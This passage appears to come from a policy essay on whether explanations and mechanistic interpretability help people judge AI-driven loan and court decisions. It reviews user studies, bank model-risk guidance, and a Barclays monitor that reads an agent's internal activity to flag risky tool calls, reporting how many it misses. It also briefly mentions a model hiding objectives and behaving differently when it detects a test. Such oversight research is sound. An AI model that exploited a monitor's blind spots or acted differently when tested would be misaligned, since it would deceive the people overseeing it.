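Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw normal charts, and the others saw charts with the variable names rearranged so that the least important variables appeared to be the most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but they didn't make people significantly less willing to deploy it or more likely to voice suspicions. Depending on the type of chart, between 2% and 6% of participants could accurately describe what its scores meant, and about half didn't understand them at all.

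People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and with less effort. Those with more machine-learning experience also read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. Data scientists may still be able to use explanations, but the study shows that they need more than a popular tool and a printed tutorial.

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports more encouraging results. In interviews, ten practitioners tried a different explanation tool, and most used it successfully to answer questions, though they struggled with background concepts such as prior probabilities. The paper concludes that even experienced practitioners need well-designed tutorials.

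A harder test is whether an explanation reveals a flaw that nobody has told the user to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, showed 200 people a model that identified dog breeds and asked how likely they were to recommend it for use. About half had trained a model before. Some saw a sound model, and others saw one that relied on an irrelevant cue the researchers had added to its training photos. The researchers warned half of the participants about such cues.

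They compared three kinds of explanation with a control group that saw only the model's predictions. The first, an input attribution, highlighted the important parts of each photo. The second showed the training photos that had most influenced the prediction. The third, TCAV, finds the pattern of internal activity corresponding to a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes, and measures how much the prediction depends on it. The table gives the median recommendation in each group, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

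| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Input attribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training photos | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation made people doubt the flawed model more than the control group did, but no group clearly rejected it. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it. These medians are rough, since the warned participants in the control group implausibly rated the flawed model higher than the sound one.

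Of the methods in these experiments, TCAV is the closest to mechanistic interpretability because it reads concepts from a model's internal activity. Its success suggests it could help an engineer who already suspects that the bank's model uses gender. It is less promising for someone with no suspicion, because the user has to choose the concept in advance. In the hidden-objective exercise, three teams found a flaw that nobody had described to them, but they were specialists with access to the model's weights and training data.

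Adebayo and colleagues also ran automated tests, in which input attributions often highlighted an irrelevant mark even when the model wasn't relying on it. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but it had trouble detecting a blurred background even when the researchers tested for it. A data scientist using input attributions could therefore miss a harmful variable and also waste time on a harmless one.

### Staff who decide with a model's help

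A loan officer can't repair the model and has to decide whether to follow its advice on the application at hand.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied this kind of decision in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the model's formula, with the weight given to each fact, and others saw only its prediction. A further group had no model. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

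For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's prediction, so they understood it better. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last two apartments had an unusual layout, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who had seen a formula were less likely to correct this mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them from the layout. When a later experiment added a note pointing out that the apartments were unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In another experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing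 the model's, and those who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than similar participants had in the first two experiments.

This study is relevant to mechanistic interpretability because its models were linear formulas, so the weights on the screen were the entire mechanism, and a participant could check any prediction with a calculator. No explanation of a language model will be that complete or that simple in the near future. If a complete account of the mechanism didn't help people notice a bad prediction, a partial account of a language model may not help a loan officer either. But the mistake in this study was in the result, and anyone could have spotted it by looking at the apartment. Seeing the mechanism might help more when the fault is in the reasons for a decision, such as when a model counts an applicant's gender against her.

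Explanations of single predictions have had mixed results too. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the studies that had reported benefits, the AI was usually much better at the task than the people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone reached 87%. Explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but using the AI alone would have been more accurate.

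Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. They asked 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. In each task, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. But adding an explanation did not significantly improve on showing only how confident the AI was. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

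In a pilot with 150 people, the researchers highlighted the evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first. People were less likely to follow wrong advice than when they saw only the evidence for the first choice highlighted, probably because the added highlights prompted them to consider the alternative. A loan officer might similarly benefit from seeing the best case for approval beside the model's reasons for refusal.

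Language models make this problem more common because they give fluent explanations by default. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied 308 people who used a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The last result suggests that people read explanations critically enough to notice an inconsistency. But that wouldn't help them detect a false explanation that is consistent, as could happen if a bank's model refused an applicant because of her gender and cited her debts as the reason.

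Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In a *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing trouble from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they were shown came from deliberately biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

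The clinicians were 73.0% accurate on their own. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heat map. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with a heat map. The heat maps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, and this improvement was not statistically significant. This gives a bank a reason not to rely mainly on loan officers with explanations to protect against a biased model.

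*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. The experiments covered many tasks and kinds of explanation, so a particular explanation may still help in a particular job, but the claim that mechanistic explanations do so needs its own evidence.

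### People affected by a decision

A refused applicant has no advice to follow or reject. Studies of affected people have therefore mostly asked whether the decision seems fair.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (2018), wrote fictional cases about loans, car insurance, promotions, frozen bank accounts and overbooked flights. Each case ended badly for the person involved. The researchers interviewed 19 people about the cases, then ran two online experiments with 325 and 65 people in Britain.

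The study compared four kinds of explanation. The first listed the factors in the decision and how much each one influenced it, much like an input attribution. The second was a counterfactual, such as telling a driver that she would have paid the lowest premium if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night. The third described a similar past customer, and the fourth gave statistics about people of the same age or gender.

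In the larger experiment, each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and the kind made little difference to how fair the decisions seemed. For loans, the kind of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in how people rated the fairness of the process, going by the published test statistics. In the smaller experiment, participants saw all four explanations for the same person's case, and the figure rose to about 8%. The description of a similar customer did worst. One interviewee pointed out that if a past employee performed badly, that doesn't mean the next one will.

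A refused applicant normally gets one letter with one explanation, so the larger experiment is closer to her situation. But its published tests compare the four kinds of explanation with one another, so they don't show whether getting an explanation was better than getting none. The people in the cases were also fictional, and the explanations didn't come from real models.

The interviews may explain why the kind of explanation mattered so little. People often objected to the facts the computer had used, whatever form the explanation took. "You don't choose where you're born, you don't choose your gender", one said. Several wanted to know what the person affected could have done differently, which they could learn from the counterfactuals but not from the statistics. Binns and colleagues suggest that people may have strong intuitions about which facts a system should be allowed to use. This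 fits Selbst and Barocas's argument that people usually rely on intuition to get from a description of a decision to a judgement about it.

Those interviews also lend some support to Kolarova and Schmude (2025). *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* argues that affected people need to know a system's purpose and the values behind its use, as well as how it weighs its inputs. It is a position paper rather than an experiment, and it is still unclear whether such a justification helps people recognise an unfair decision or just makes the decision more palatable.

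*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found in two earlier experiments that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. Making the AI's decisions easier to interpret and giving people a hearing each narrowed the gap. The gap seemed to depend mostly on how accurate and thorough people believed each kind of judge to be.

University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin publicised a newer study in a press release on 10 November 2026, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (ResponseSource). The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with AI assistance. They told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

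With an explanation, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 if they learned how it had reached its recommendation. The press release gives no standard deviations, so these differences can't be standardised, but a fall of 0.8 or 0.9 points is large enough to matter if it carries over to real cases.

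This may not be good news for the people who lose in court, although the press release presents it as good news for the courts. A general description of how an AI works gives someone almost no information about whether the ruling in their case was right. Yet it reduced people's intention to appeal nearly as much as an explanation of the recommendation did. Feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust. These results suggest that people responded mainly to the courtesy of being given an explanation, not to what they learned from it.

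*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes between the value of contesting a decision as a way to correct mistakes and its value in respecting people's dignity. If explanations discourage people with strong grounds for appeal as much as people with weak ones, more wrong rulings will stand. The press release doesn't mention any comparison between right and wrong rulings, so we can't tell whether the explanations mainly discouraged weak appeals.

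Binns and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2018, warning that a style of explanation might exploit people's cognitive biases and so make decisions seem more just than they are. A bank that judged its refusal letters by how few complaints they drew would have an incentive to find such a style.

It is also unclear how people behave when the loss is real. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (July 2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the British justice system affected the people whose cases went through them. The evaluations it found covered the experience of the people operating the tools.

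### Mechanistic explanations have hardly been tested on people

Nearly all of these studies used input attributions, counterfactuals, simple formulas or text. The few studies that have given people mechanistic outputs mostly involved researchers.

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) tested SAEfarer, a tool that displays a model's internal features, on a model that sorts news articles. The sparse autoencoder had 6,144 features, too many to read through, so the tool ranks them by how strongly they are associated with particular predictions or errors. A bank engineer could use the same approach to list the features most often active when a loan model wrongly rejects an applicant.

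Five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability used the tool for 30 minutes. They liked it and found the rankings helpful, but they had trouble working out what some features meant. The tool showed only a few words around the point where a feature was most active. When a user pasted the same words into the test box, the feature didn't always respond the same way, because the rest of the article also affected it. Some features had no clear meaning. Specialists had these problems with news articles, so a loan officer would need a lot of help to use the tool on applicants' letters.

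Another study, *SAEExplainer* (2026), tested whether people could use written descriptions of features. Three people each read descriptions of 50 features and chose which of two similar texts would activate each feature. They were right 87% of the time with descriptions from the new method, compared with 62–63% for two existing methods and 50% for guessing. This is one of the few direct measurements of how well people understand descriptions of a model's internals, and it shows that better wording can help a great deal. But the study had only three readers, and they predicted what would activate a feature, not what the model would decide. Someone could know exactly which letters activate the gender feature and still not know whether it affected a refusal.

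Researchers sometimes replace human readers with a language model. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra uses the explanations to predict which of two images will activate a feature more strongly. This allows tests on 5,000 image pairs for each combination of model and dataset, which would be slow and expensive with people. It's a sensible way to compare descriptions, but a language model's success with an explanation doesn't guarantee that a loan applicant would understand it.

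The closest thing to a test with ordinary users is *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, a 2024 study cited by Sharkey and colleagues. Yida Chen and colleagues found that an open language model held internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social class. They built a display that showed these estimates during a conversation and let the user change them. People who tried it liked seeing the estimates and felt more in control, and the display helped them find biased behaviour.

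This is very close to the gender feature in the loan example, and it shows that people don't need to understand a neural network to use a finding about its internals. But the study was small and mainly about how people experienced the display. It didn't test whether they could tell which answers the estimates had affected. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether an attribution graph, or a plain-language account of one, helps loan officers, refused applicants or judges make better decisions.

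Until someone tests mechanistic explanations on users, studies of other explanations are the best guide, though only to some questions. Their findings about how people respond to explanations probably apply to mechanistic ones too. People took a chart at face value because the tool was popular, overlooked an odd apartment because the screen showed too much else, and followed wrong advice because it came with an explanation. None of this depended on how the explanation had been produced. A mechanistic explanation may make people more credulous, because it sounds more scientific and is harder for them to check.

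Findings about the defects of particular methods carry over less well to mechanistic explanations. An applicant could carefully read an input attribution for the entries on her form and still not learn that the model had inferred her gender from her letter. A mechanistic method might reveal that inference. The poor record of input attributions is therefore weak evidence that mechanistic findings would fail too. It is better evidence against assuming that a more faithful explanation will automatically lead to better decisions.

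### An experiment that could settle the question

The loan example could be turned into an experiment. Researchers would invite women to write a short letter applying for a real payment of, say, £50. A model would score the letters and refuse some of them, using a rule that the researchers had chosen:

*score = quality of the letter − penalty if the letter suggests that a woman wrote it*

The researchers would train a neural network to reproduce this rule and leave out any letter on which the two disagreed. They could then identify the refusals caused by the penalty without using any of the explanation methods under test, because those letters would have passed on quality alone.

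They would assign each refused woman at random to one of five groups. The first would get no explanation. The second would get a counterfactual based on the letter's quality. The third would learn what happened when the researchers rewrote her letter to suggest a man had written it and ran it through the model again. The fourth would get a plain-language account of what an engineer found inside the model. The fifth would get a similar account from somebody else's refusal, to measure how much of the effect comes from just receiving something that sounds scientific.

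Each woman would then decide whether to contest the refusal, at a small cost to herself. For each group, the researchers would calculate:

*D = share who contest when the penalty decided the refusal − share who contest when it didn't*

A useful explanation would raise D, while one that made everyone more likely to contest, or everyone less likely, would leave it roughly unchanged. Women with good letters might be more willing to contest anyway, but random assignment would make this equally true of every group. The researchers would also record trust and perceived fairness, to see whether these rose in the fifth group, where the explanation was worthless. Afterwards they would tell all the participants the truth and pay them in full.

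The study would need up to about 780 women for each combination of explanation and type of refusal to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in D between two groups. That makes about 7,800 refused applicants in all, roughly twice as many people as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited. This would be expensive but feasible. Comparing only the third and fourth groups would take about 3,100 applicants.

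The researchers could give the same refusals to loan officers, who would decide which to overturn. Each officer could judge dozens, so the study would need far fewer people. The researchers would warn half of the officers to look for gender bias, because warnings mattered in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. They would also ask half to record their own judgement before seeing the model's, which may have helped people in the apartment study.

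The fourth group should receive two versions of the mechanistic account. An engineer would write one using current tools, with any mistakes that result, and the researchers would write the other from the rule they already knew. If only the second version helped, better tools would be worth waiting for. If neither did, the problem would lie with the readers or the wording, and a more accurate account of the model wouldn't solve it.

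If the mechanistic account raised D more than the rewritten letter did, that would strongly support the mechanisms view. If the rewritten letter raised D just as much, outside testing would be enough for this purpose, as the records view suggests, and would take much less work.

The researchers would test the reasons view by repeating the experiment with a penalty for long sentences, which intuition doesn't help people judge. Half of the women would also receive the bank's defence of the rule, and independent lawyers would decide beforehand which kinds of applicant the defence was sound for. If the women could identify the unfair refusals only when they had the defence, the mechanism alone would not have been enough. If the defence stopped them from contesting even the unfair refusals, the bank's reasons would have left them worse off.

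## What financial supervisors and outside assessors ask to see

The bank's supervisor has to judge how the bank runs the model across all its lending, so it would need other evidence even if that experiment showed that refused applicants can use mechanistic explanations. Most of what the supervisor asks for belongs to model risk management, the rules and routines financial firms use to validate, document and monitor their models. The aim is to stop a bank from losing money, misstating its accounts or making bad decisions because it trusted a model too much.

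*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, describes the usual routine. The bank in the loan example would list its model in an inventory and rate the model's risk by how complex it is and how much lending depends on it. The developers would document the model's purpose, data and assumptions. Someone independent enough to be objective would validate the model, normally before its first use, and the bank would then monitor whether it still performed as expected. Internal audit would check that everyone had followed the routine.

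The regulators' central idea is "effective challenge". Someone should examine the model critically, and that person needs the expertise to find fault with it, the independence to say so and the standing to get it changed. This definition doesn't mention explaining the model, but it is hard to challenge a model that you don't understand.

### Who has to understand what

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mentioned explainability by name, but it was implicit in most of the guidelines. The table combines what these guidelines expect of people inside a bank with what newer AI policies would give customers and what the paper proposes for supervisors.

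| Audience | What they should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Board and senior management | Understand the model well enough to challenge it, and know the limits of its outputs |
| Developers | Document the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations |
| Independent validators | Judge whether the design is sound and suits its purpose |
| Staff who use the model | Question its assumptions when its outputs don't make sense |
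| Internal audit | Check that the bank follows its own rules on models |
| Supervisor | Assess why the model made particular predictions |
| Customers | Learn that AI was involved, roughly how it contributed to the decision, and how to complain |

Most existing requirements don't specify how an explanation should differ between these audiences, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that may need to change. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, already examines explainability more closely when a firm has to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself.

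Complexity raises a model's risk rating, and a higher rating brings stricter requirements, so the guidelines call for the most explanation of the models that are hardest to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe this as ironic, but it is also reasonable, because a bank is most likely to miss a fault in a model that nobody there understands.

The available techniques may not meet the demand. Besides the problems with faithfulness and stability described earlier, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that an explanation drawn from one population may not hold for a wider one, and that a misleading explanation can look plausible. They also cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. A bank could therefore document a complex model thoroughly without anyone at the supervisor understanding it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that banks use several techniques together,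 and that authorities train their own staff to read the results.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention attribution graphs only in a box on language models, where they say the graphs offer "a glimpse" into Claude 3.5 Haiku and are meant to trace some of its intermediate steps. They don't propose that supervisors ask for such graphs. They expect language models to remain hard to explain, because firms may never learn how the underlying models were trained or on what data. An attribution graph wouldn't give firms that information.

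### Safeguards in place of an explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors sometimes let a bank use a model that falls short of the explainability standard. The bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by comparing their performance under very different conditions. The complex model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better", and its shortfall in explainability would have to be limited.

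The bank would then accept extra safeguards. The bank or an outside party would frequently test whether the model's results are stable and repeatable. The bank would also monitor the outputs, manage its data more strictly and give people more oversight of the decisions. Automatic circuit breakers would stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions. For the most consequential uses, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly if it found a serious flaw.

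Models that set a bank's capital requirements would face tighter limits. A supervisor could allow them for only some kinds of lending, or could impose a stricter output floor. Banks must hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. A bank with a flattering model could report too little risk, so the floor ties its figure to the one from a standard formula:

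*risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the bank's own figure) and (floor × standard figure)*

Suppose the standard formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. The Basel III floor, when fully phased in, is 72.5% of the formula's figure, so the bank must use €72.5 billion. If the supervisor set the floor for AI models at 85%, the bank would have to use €85 billion. The supervisor doesn't need to know why the model's figure is low, because the floor limits the harm a wrong figure can do.

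This approach puts the records view into practice and is a sensible way to protect a bank's solvency, but it does much less for the applicant. A model that marks down every letter by a woman could pass a stability test because it would do the same thing each time. The output floor wouldn't help her either, since it guards against underestimating risk and her complaint is that the model overestimated hers. Output monitoring would protect her only if the bank compared refusals for similar men and women, which the paper doesn't specify.

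The conditions for a waiver are also hard to apply. Somebody has to decide whether a model's explainability gap is limited, but there is no accepted way to measure how good an explanation is. If supervisors read that requirement strictly, it would exclude large language models, the models for which banks might most want a waiver.

### The American guidance of April 2026

US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models with SR 26-2. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely.

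Interpretability appears once, in the part on conceptual soundness, or whether a model's design makes sense. Validators of a traditional model can examine the theory behind it. For other models, the Federal Reserve and its partners suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. They treat interpretability as one option among several and don't define it, so a bank could reasonably count SHAP values as an interpretability measure.

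Outcomes analysis, a separate part of validation, compares the model's predictions with what happened, such as how many borrowers defaulted. The long-sentences rule shows why a bank needs both checks. If applicants who write long sentences default slightly more often, the rule will pass the outcomes analysis. Only someone checking conceptual soundness would ask why sentence length should be related to repaying a loan, and they would first have to discover that the model uses it. Mechanistic work could help them do that. Benchmarking might also help, because if a simple model based on income and debt predicted defaults almost as well, the bank could use it instead.

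But this guidance doesn't apply to the models that mechanistic researchers mostly study. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls based on their own risk management practices. The guidance covers an ordinary credit-scoring model, but probably not a language model that reads applicants' letters for the same decision, and certainly not an agent that collects the documents and sends the refusals. A US bank could therefore face more detailed expectations for its simpler model than for the one it understands least.

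### Singapore, Canada and the insurance supervisors

By contrast, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Firms must assign clear accountability for AI risks and manage those risks from development to retirement, in proportion to how serious they are. The guidelines take effect a year later, and firms may introduce them in phases.

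The November 2025 draft listed transparency and explainability alongside other controls, including fairness, human oversight, testing and monitoring. Fintech News Singapore reports that firms were to adjust these controls to the importance of the risk, which depended on an AI system's impact, its complexity and how much the firm relied on it. MAS had noted in 2024 that there were no established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI, so it makes sense that the draft didn't rely on explanation alone. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what extra guidance would be useful for agents.

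Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, made the most direct demand for understanding in its 2023 draft of Guideline E-23, which it has since finalised. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues single out the draft because it expected validators to make sure that the people concerned could understand a model. They also cite it for the general requirement that it be possible to explain *how* a model reached an outcome, and they doubt that deep neural networks could meet a strict reading of that requirement. Of the demands in the guidelines they reviewed, this one comes closest to requiring a mechanistic explanation. But a validator could satisfy a looser reading with a clear account of the inputs that matter, which most banks can produce.

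The International Association of Insurance Supervisors gives the most practical advice on what to do when an explanation falls short. In its 2025 paper, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, an insurer can restrict itself to simple models, or use a complex one only to challenge and refine a traditional model. It can also deploy a complex model, provided it uses an explanation tool such as SHAP and recognises the tool's limits. If the risks are high or the tool isn't good enough, the insurer should consider a simpler model. If it still wants to use a model it can't explain adequately, it needs human oversight and other guardrails, which it must document.

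The association also wants insurers to match each explanation to its recipient, with more technical detail for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders. This supports part of the mechanisms view, since one model can need several accounts at different levels of detail, but the association doesn't say that all of them should come from studying the model's internals. An insurer could give its auditor test results and a full set of SHAP values, and give the policyholder a sentence about driving history.

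### What mechanistic evidence would add

None of these documents requires mechanistic evidence. The American one would accept it, and the Canadian draft asked a question that it might answer.

Supervisors have good reasons not to demand mechanistic detail yet. Current methods give satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, which is too few to make their use a condition for approving a model, and two competent teams might give the supervisor different circuits. Many questions also have a simpler test. The paired letters, for example, can reveal gender bias without anyone first finding the right feature.

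Mechanistic evidence would be most useful in assessing conceptual soundness. A neural network has no theory for a validator to examine. Evidence that the network relies on the debts described in a letter, rather than the writer's style, would give the validator a reason to expect it to keep working when the applicants change.

Mechanistic detail might also help with model updates. Guidelines often tell banks what to do when they change a model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that nobody has settled what counts as a change in an AI model, which may update itself as new data arrive. Two versions could give the same answers on a bank's tests but reach them differently. Comparing their internals might reveal this, but it would also produce false alarms, because features can shift between versions without affecting the decision.

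### The Barclays monitor

Tatsat and Shater (2026), who work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, made one of the few attempts to apply these methods to a bank's problems. In *Beyond the Black Box*, they built a monitor that reads an AI agent's internal activity just before the agent acts. They wanted a warning early enough to stop a wrong action, which logs record only after it has happened.

The monitor averages the model's activity over the last 32 tokens before the action and passes the result through sparse autoencoders at several layers. Two linear probes then read the features. One estimates whether the next step needs a tool, such as a database search:

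*probability that a tool is needed = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)*

Each *z* is the activity of one feature, and each *w* is that feature's learned weight. The constant *b* sets the starting point, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Because the total is a sum, an auditor can see which features raised it.

The other probe estimates how risky the tool call would be. Tatsat and Shater sorted the tools by keyword into low risk (looking something up), medium risk (creating a file) and high risk (logging in, sending a message or running a command). They trained the probes on records of agents' work published by NVIDIA and tested the monitor on two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

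The first probe was right about whether a tool was needed in 75.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. The risk probe scored 90.3% and 88.5%, but these figures overstate its value. Of the 987 tool calls in the GPT-OSS test, 876 were low risk, so labelling every call low risk would have scored 88.8%. The published counts are more informative. Of 69 high-risk actions, the probe caught 49 and missed 20, and it also raised 20 false alarms. It would be useful as an additional check, but a bank that relied on it alone would let through more than a quarter of the high-risk actions.

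The risk probe did much worse on a different set of tasks. Without retraining, its ratings matched the reference labels only 46.6% of the time for GPT-OSS and 43.7% for Gemma. In one trading task it rated all five steps high risk, including looking up account information. The labels may explain some of this, because Tatsat and Shater had to adapt them from one set of tools to another. A bank would have the same difficulty whenever it gave its agent new tools.

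Tatsat and Shater trained simpler probes directly on the raw activity of GPT-OSS, without sparse autoencoders. On the original data, this raised accuracy from 75.3% to 81.8% for tool need and from 90.3% to 94.0% for risk, which agrees with what Nanda's team found. Tatsat and Shater kept the sparse autoencoder version despite its lower accuracy because an auditor can inspect its named features, while the raw probe gives only a score.

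That is an advantage only if the feature names are informative. For Gemma they are, since all five features listed for the risk probe concern passwords, accounts or logging in. For GPT-OSS, one of the five concerns passwords, but the others include "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "coordinates, measurements, data". An auditor who asked why the monitor had blocked a payment would learn little from that list.

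Tatsat and Shater also removed the leading features from the monitor's input to see whether its predictions about tool need would change. In GPT-OSS, removing ten features reversed the prediction on four of ten test steps. In Gemma, removing 200 reversed it on one of ten. Because they left the agent itself untouched, the experiment shows what the monitor relied on but not what made the agent act. They acknowledge this and leave removing features from the agent to future work. If the bank's agent sent a refusal to the wrong person, the monitor's record could show that a warning had appeared, but it couldn't explain the mistake.

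The most developed use of these methods in banking is as a safeguard, not an explanation. It would fit among the monitoring and circuit breakers that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want for models nobody can fully explain. Barclays doesn't appear to depend on it yet. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, calls it a "research setup", and the paper only outlines how a bank would use the warnings to pause or block an action.

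In *Beyond the Black Box*, an earlier paper closer to the loan example, Tatsat and Shater (2025) looked for features in a Gemma model that respond to biased language about borrowers. They then scored each loan note by the share of active features that were of this kind and flagged notes above a threshold. A note calling a single mother with irregular income a high risk scored 0.41, while one that mentioned only income and debts scored 0.25.

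The published demonstration covers five invented notes, most of which a careful reader would have sorted the same way. It detects bias in what somebody wrote about an applicant, but it wouldn't detect a model inferring the writer's gender from a neutral letter and marking her down. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge more generally that finding an important component inside a model doesn't always show how much a factor such as a credit score influenced the decision. They recommend combining mechanistic methods with ordinary input attribution.

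### When the bank only rents the model

Both Barclays studies used open models, whose weights anyone can download. Many banks instead rent closed models, sending text to the developer's servers and receiving text back. These banks can't access the weights or the internal activity, so they couldn't run the Barclays monitor or suppress a gender feature.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that financial firms generally lack the money and computing power to develop large language models, and that suppliers may refuse to explain theirs for commercial reasons. A bank could run an open-weight model on its own machines, which would make mechanistic tests possible. But that model would usually be less capable, and having the weights wouldn't show what data it was trained on.

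Supervisors disagree about how much a bank must know about a model it didn't build. Under the United Arab Emirates' standards, a third-party model that the bank doesn't fully understand is not fit for purpose. Taken literally, this would rule out every large language model, whether or not the bank rents it. Japan's principles allow validators to work from the best information available if necessary. The Federal Reserve and its partners recognise that a supplier may withhold its code, data and methods, but they still expect the bank to understand the model's design and check its performance.

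Singapore holds financial firms responsible for the AI they use, even when others develop, operate or provide it, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. A bank that can't look inside a model can still reasonably be held responsible for it, because the bank chose the supplier, decided what to use the model for, and can refuse to use a model that it can't test well enough. If renting a model reduced a bank's responsibility, banks would have a reason to prefer the models they knew least about.

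The bank can still test the model from outside, but it has to rely on the developer, or someone the developer gives access, to learn anything about the internals. Anthropic already runs monitors on its own models' internal activity, and a developer could sell warnings from such monitors to its customers. These warnings would be useful, but the bank couldn't check them, and the developer has an interest in the model's reputation.

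### Assessors inside the AI companies

In autumn 2026 two of the largest developers began giving outsiders more regular access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared these staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

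OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so some of the evidence may well be mechanistic.

These arrangements clearly improve on what investigators had after the Hugging Face break-in in July, when they couldn't query the main model involved. An assessor already inside the developer may be able to examine a model before the company withdraws it.

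The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, however. Examiners have access by law, and their agency can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR relies on an agreement with the company it assesses and can only report what it finds. METR does have one advantage, because it can publish its findings, while bank examiners' findings normally stay confidential.

A bank that rents Claude could put such a report in its model file. The report might answer a question that the bank can't investigate itself, such as whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. An independent assessor with access to the internals can investigate this better than anyone could by prompting the model from outside. The bank's validators would need to check which version the assessor examined, since a delayed report might describe a model that the bank no longer uses. They would also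 have to judge how much the redactions matter without seeing what was removed.

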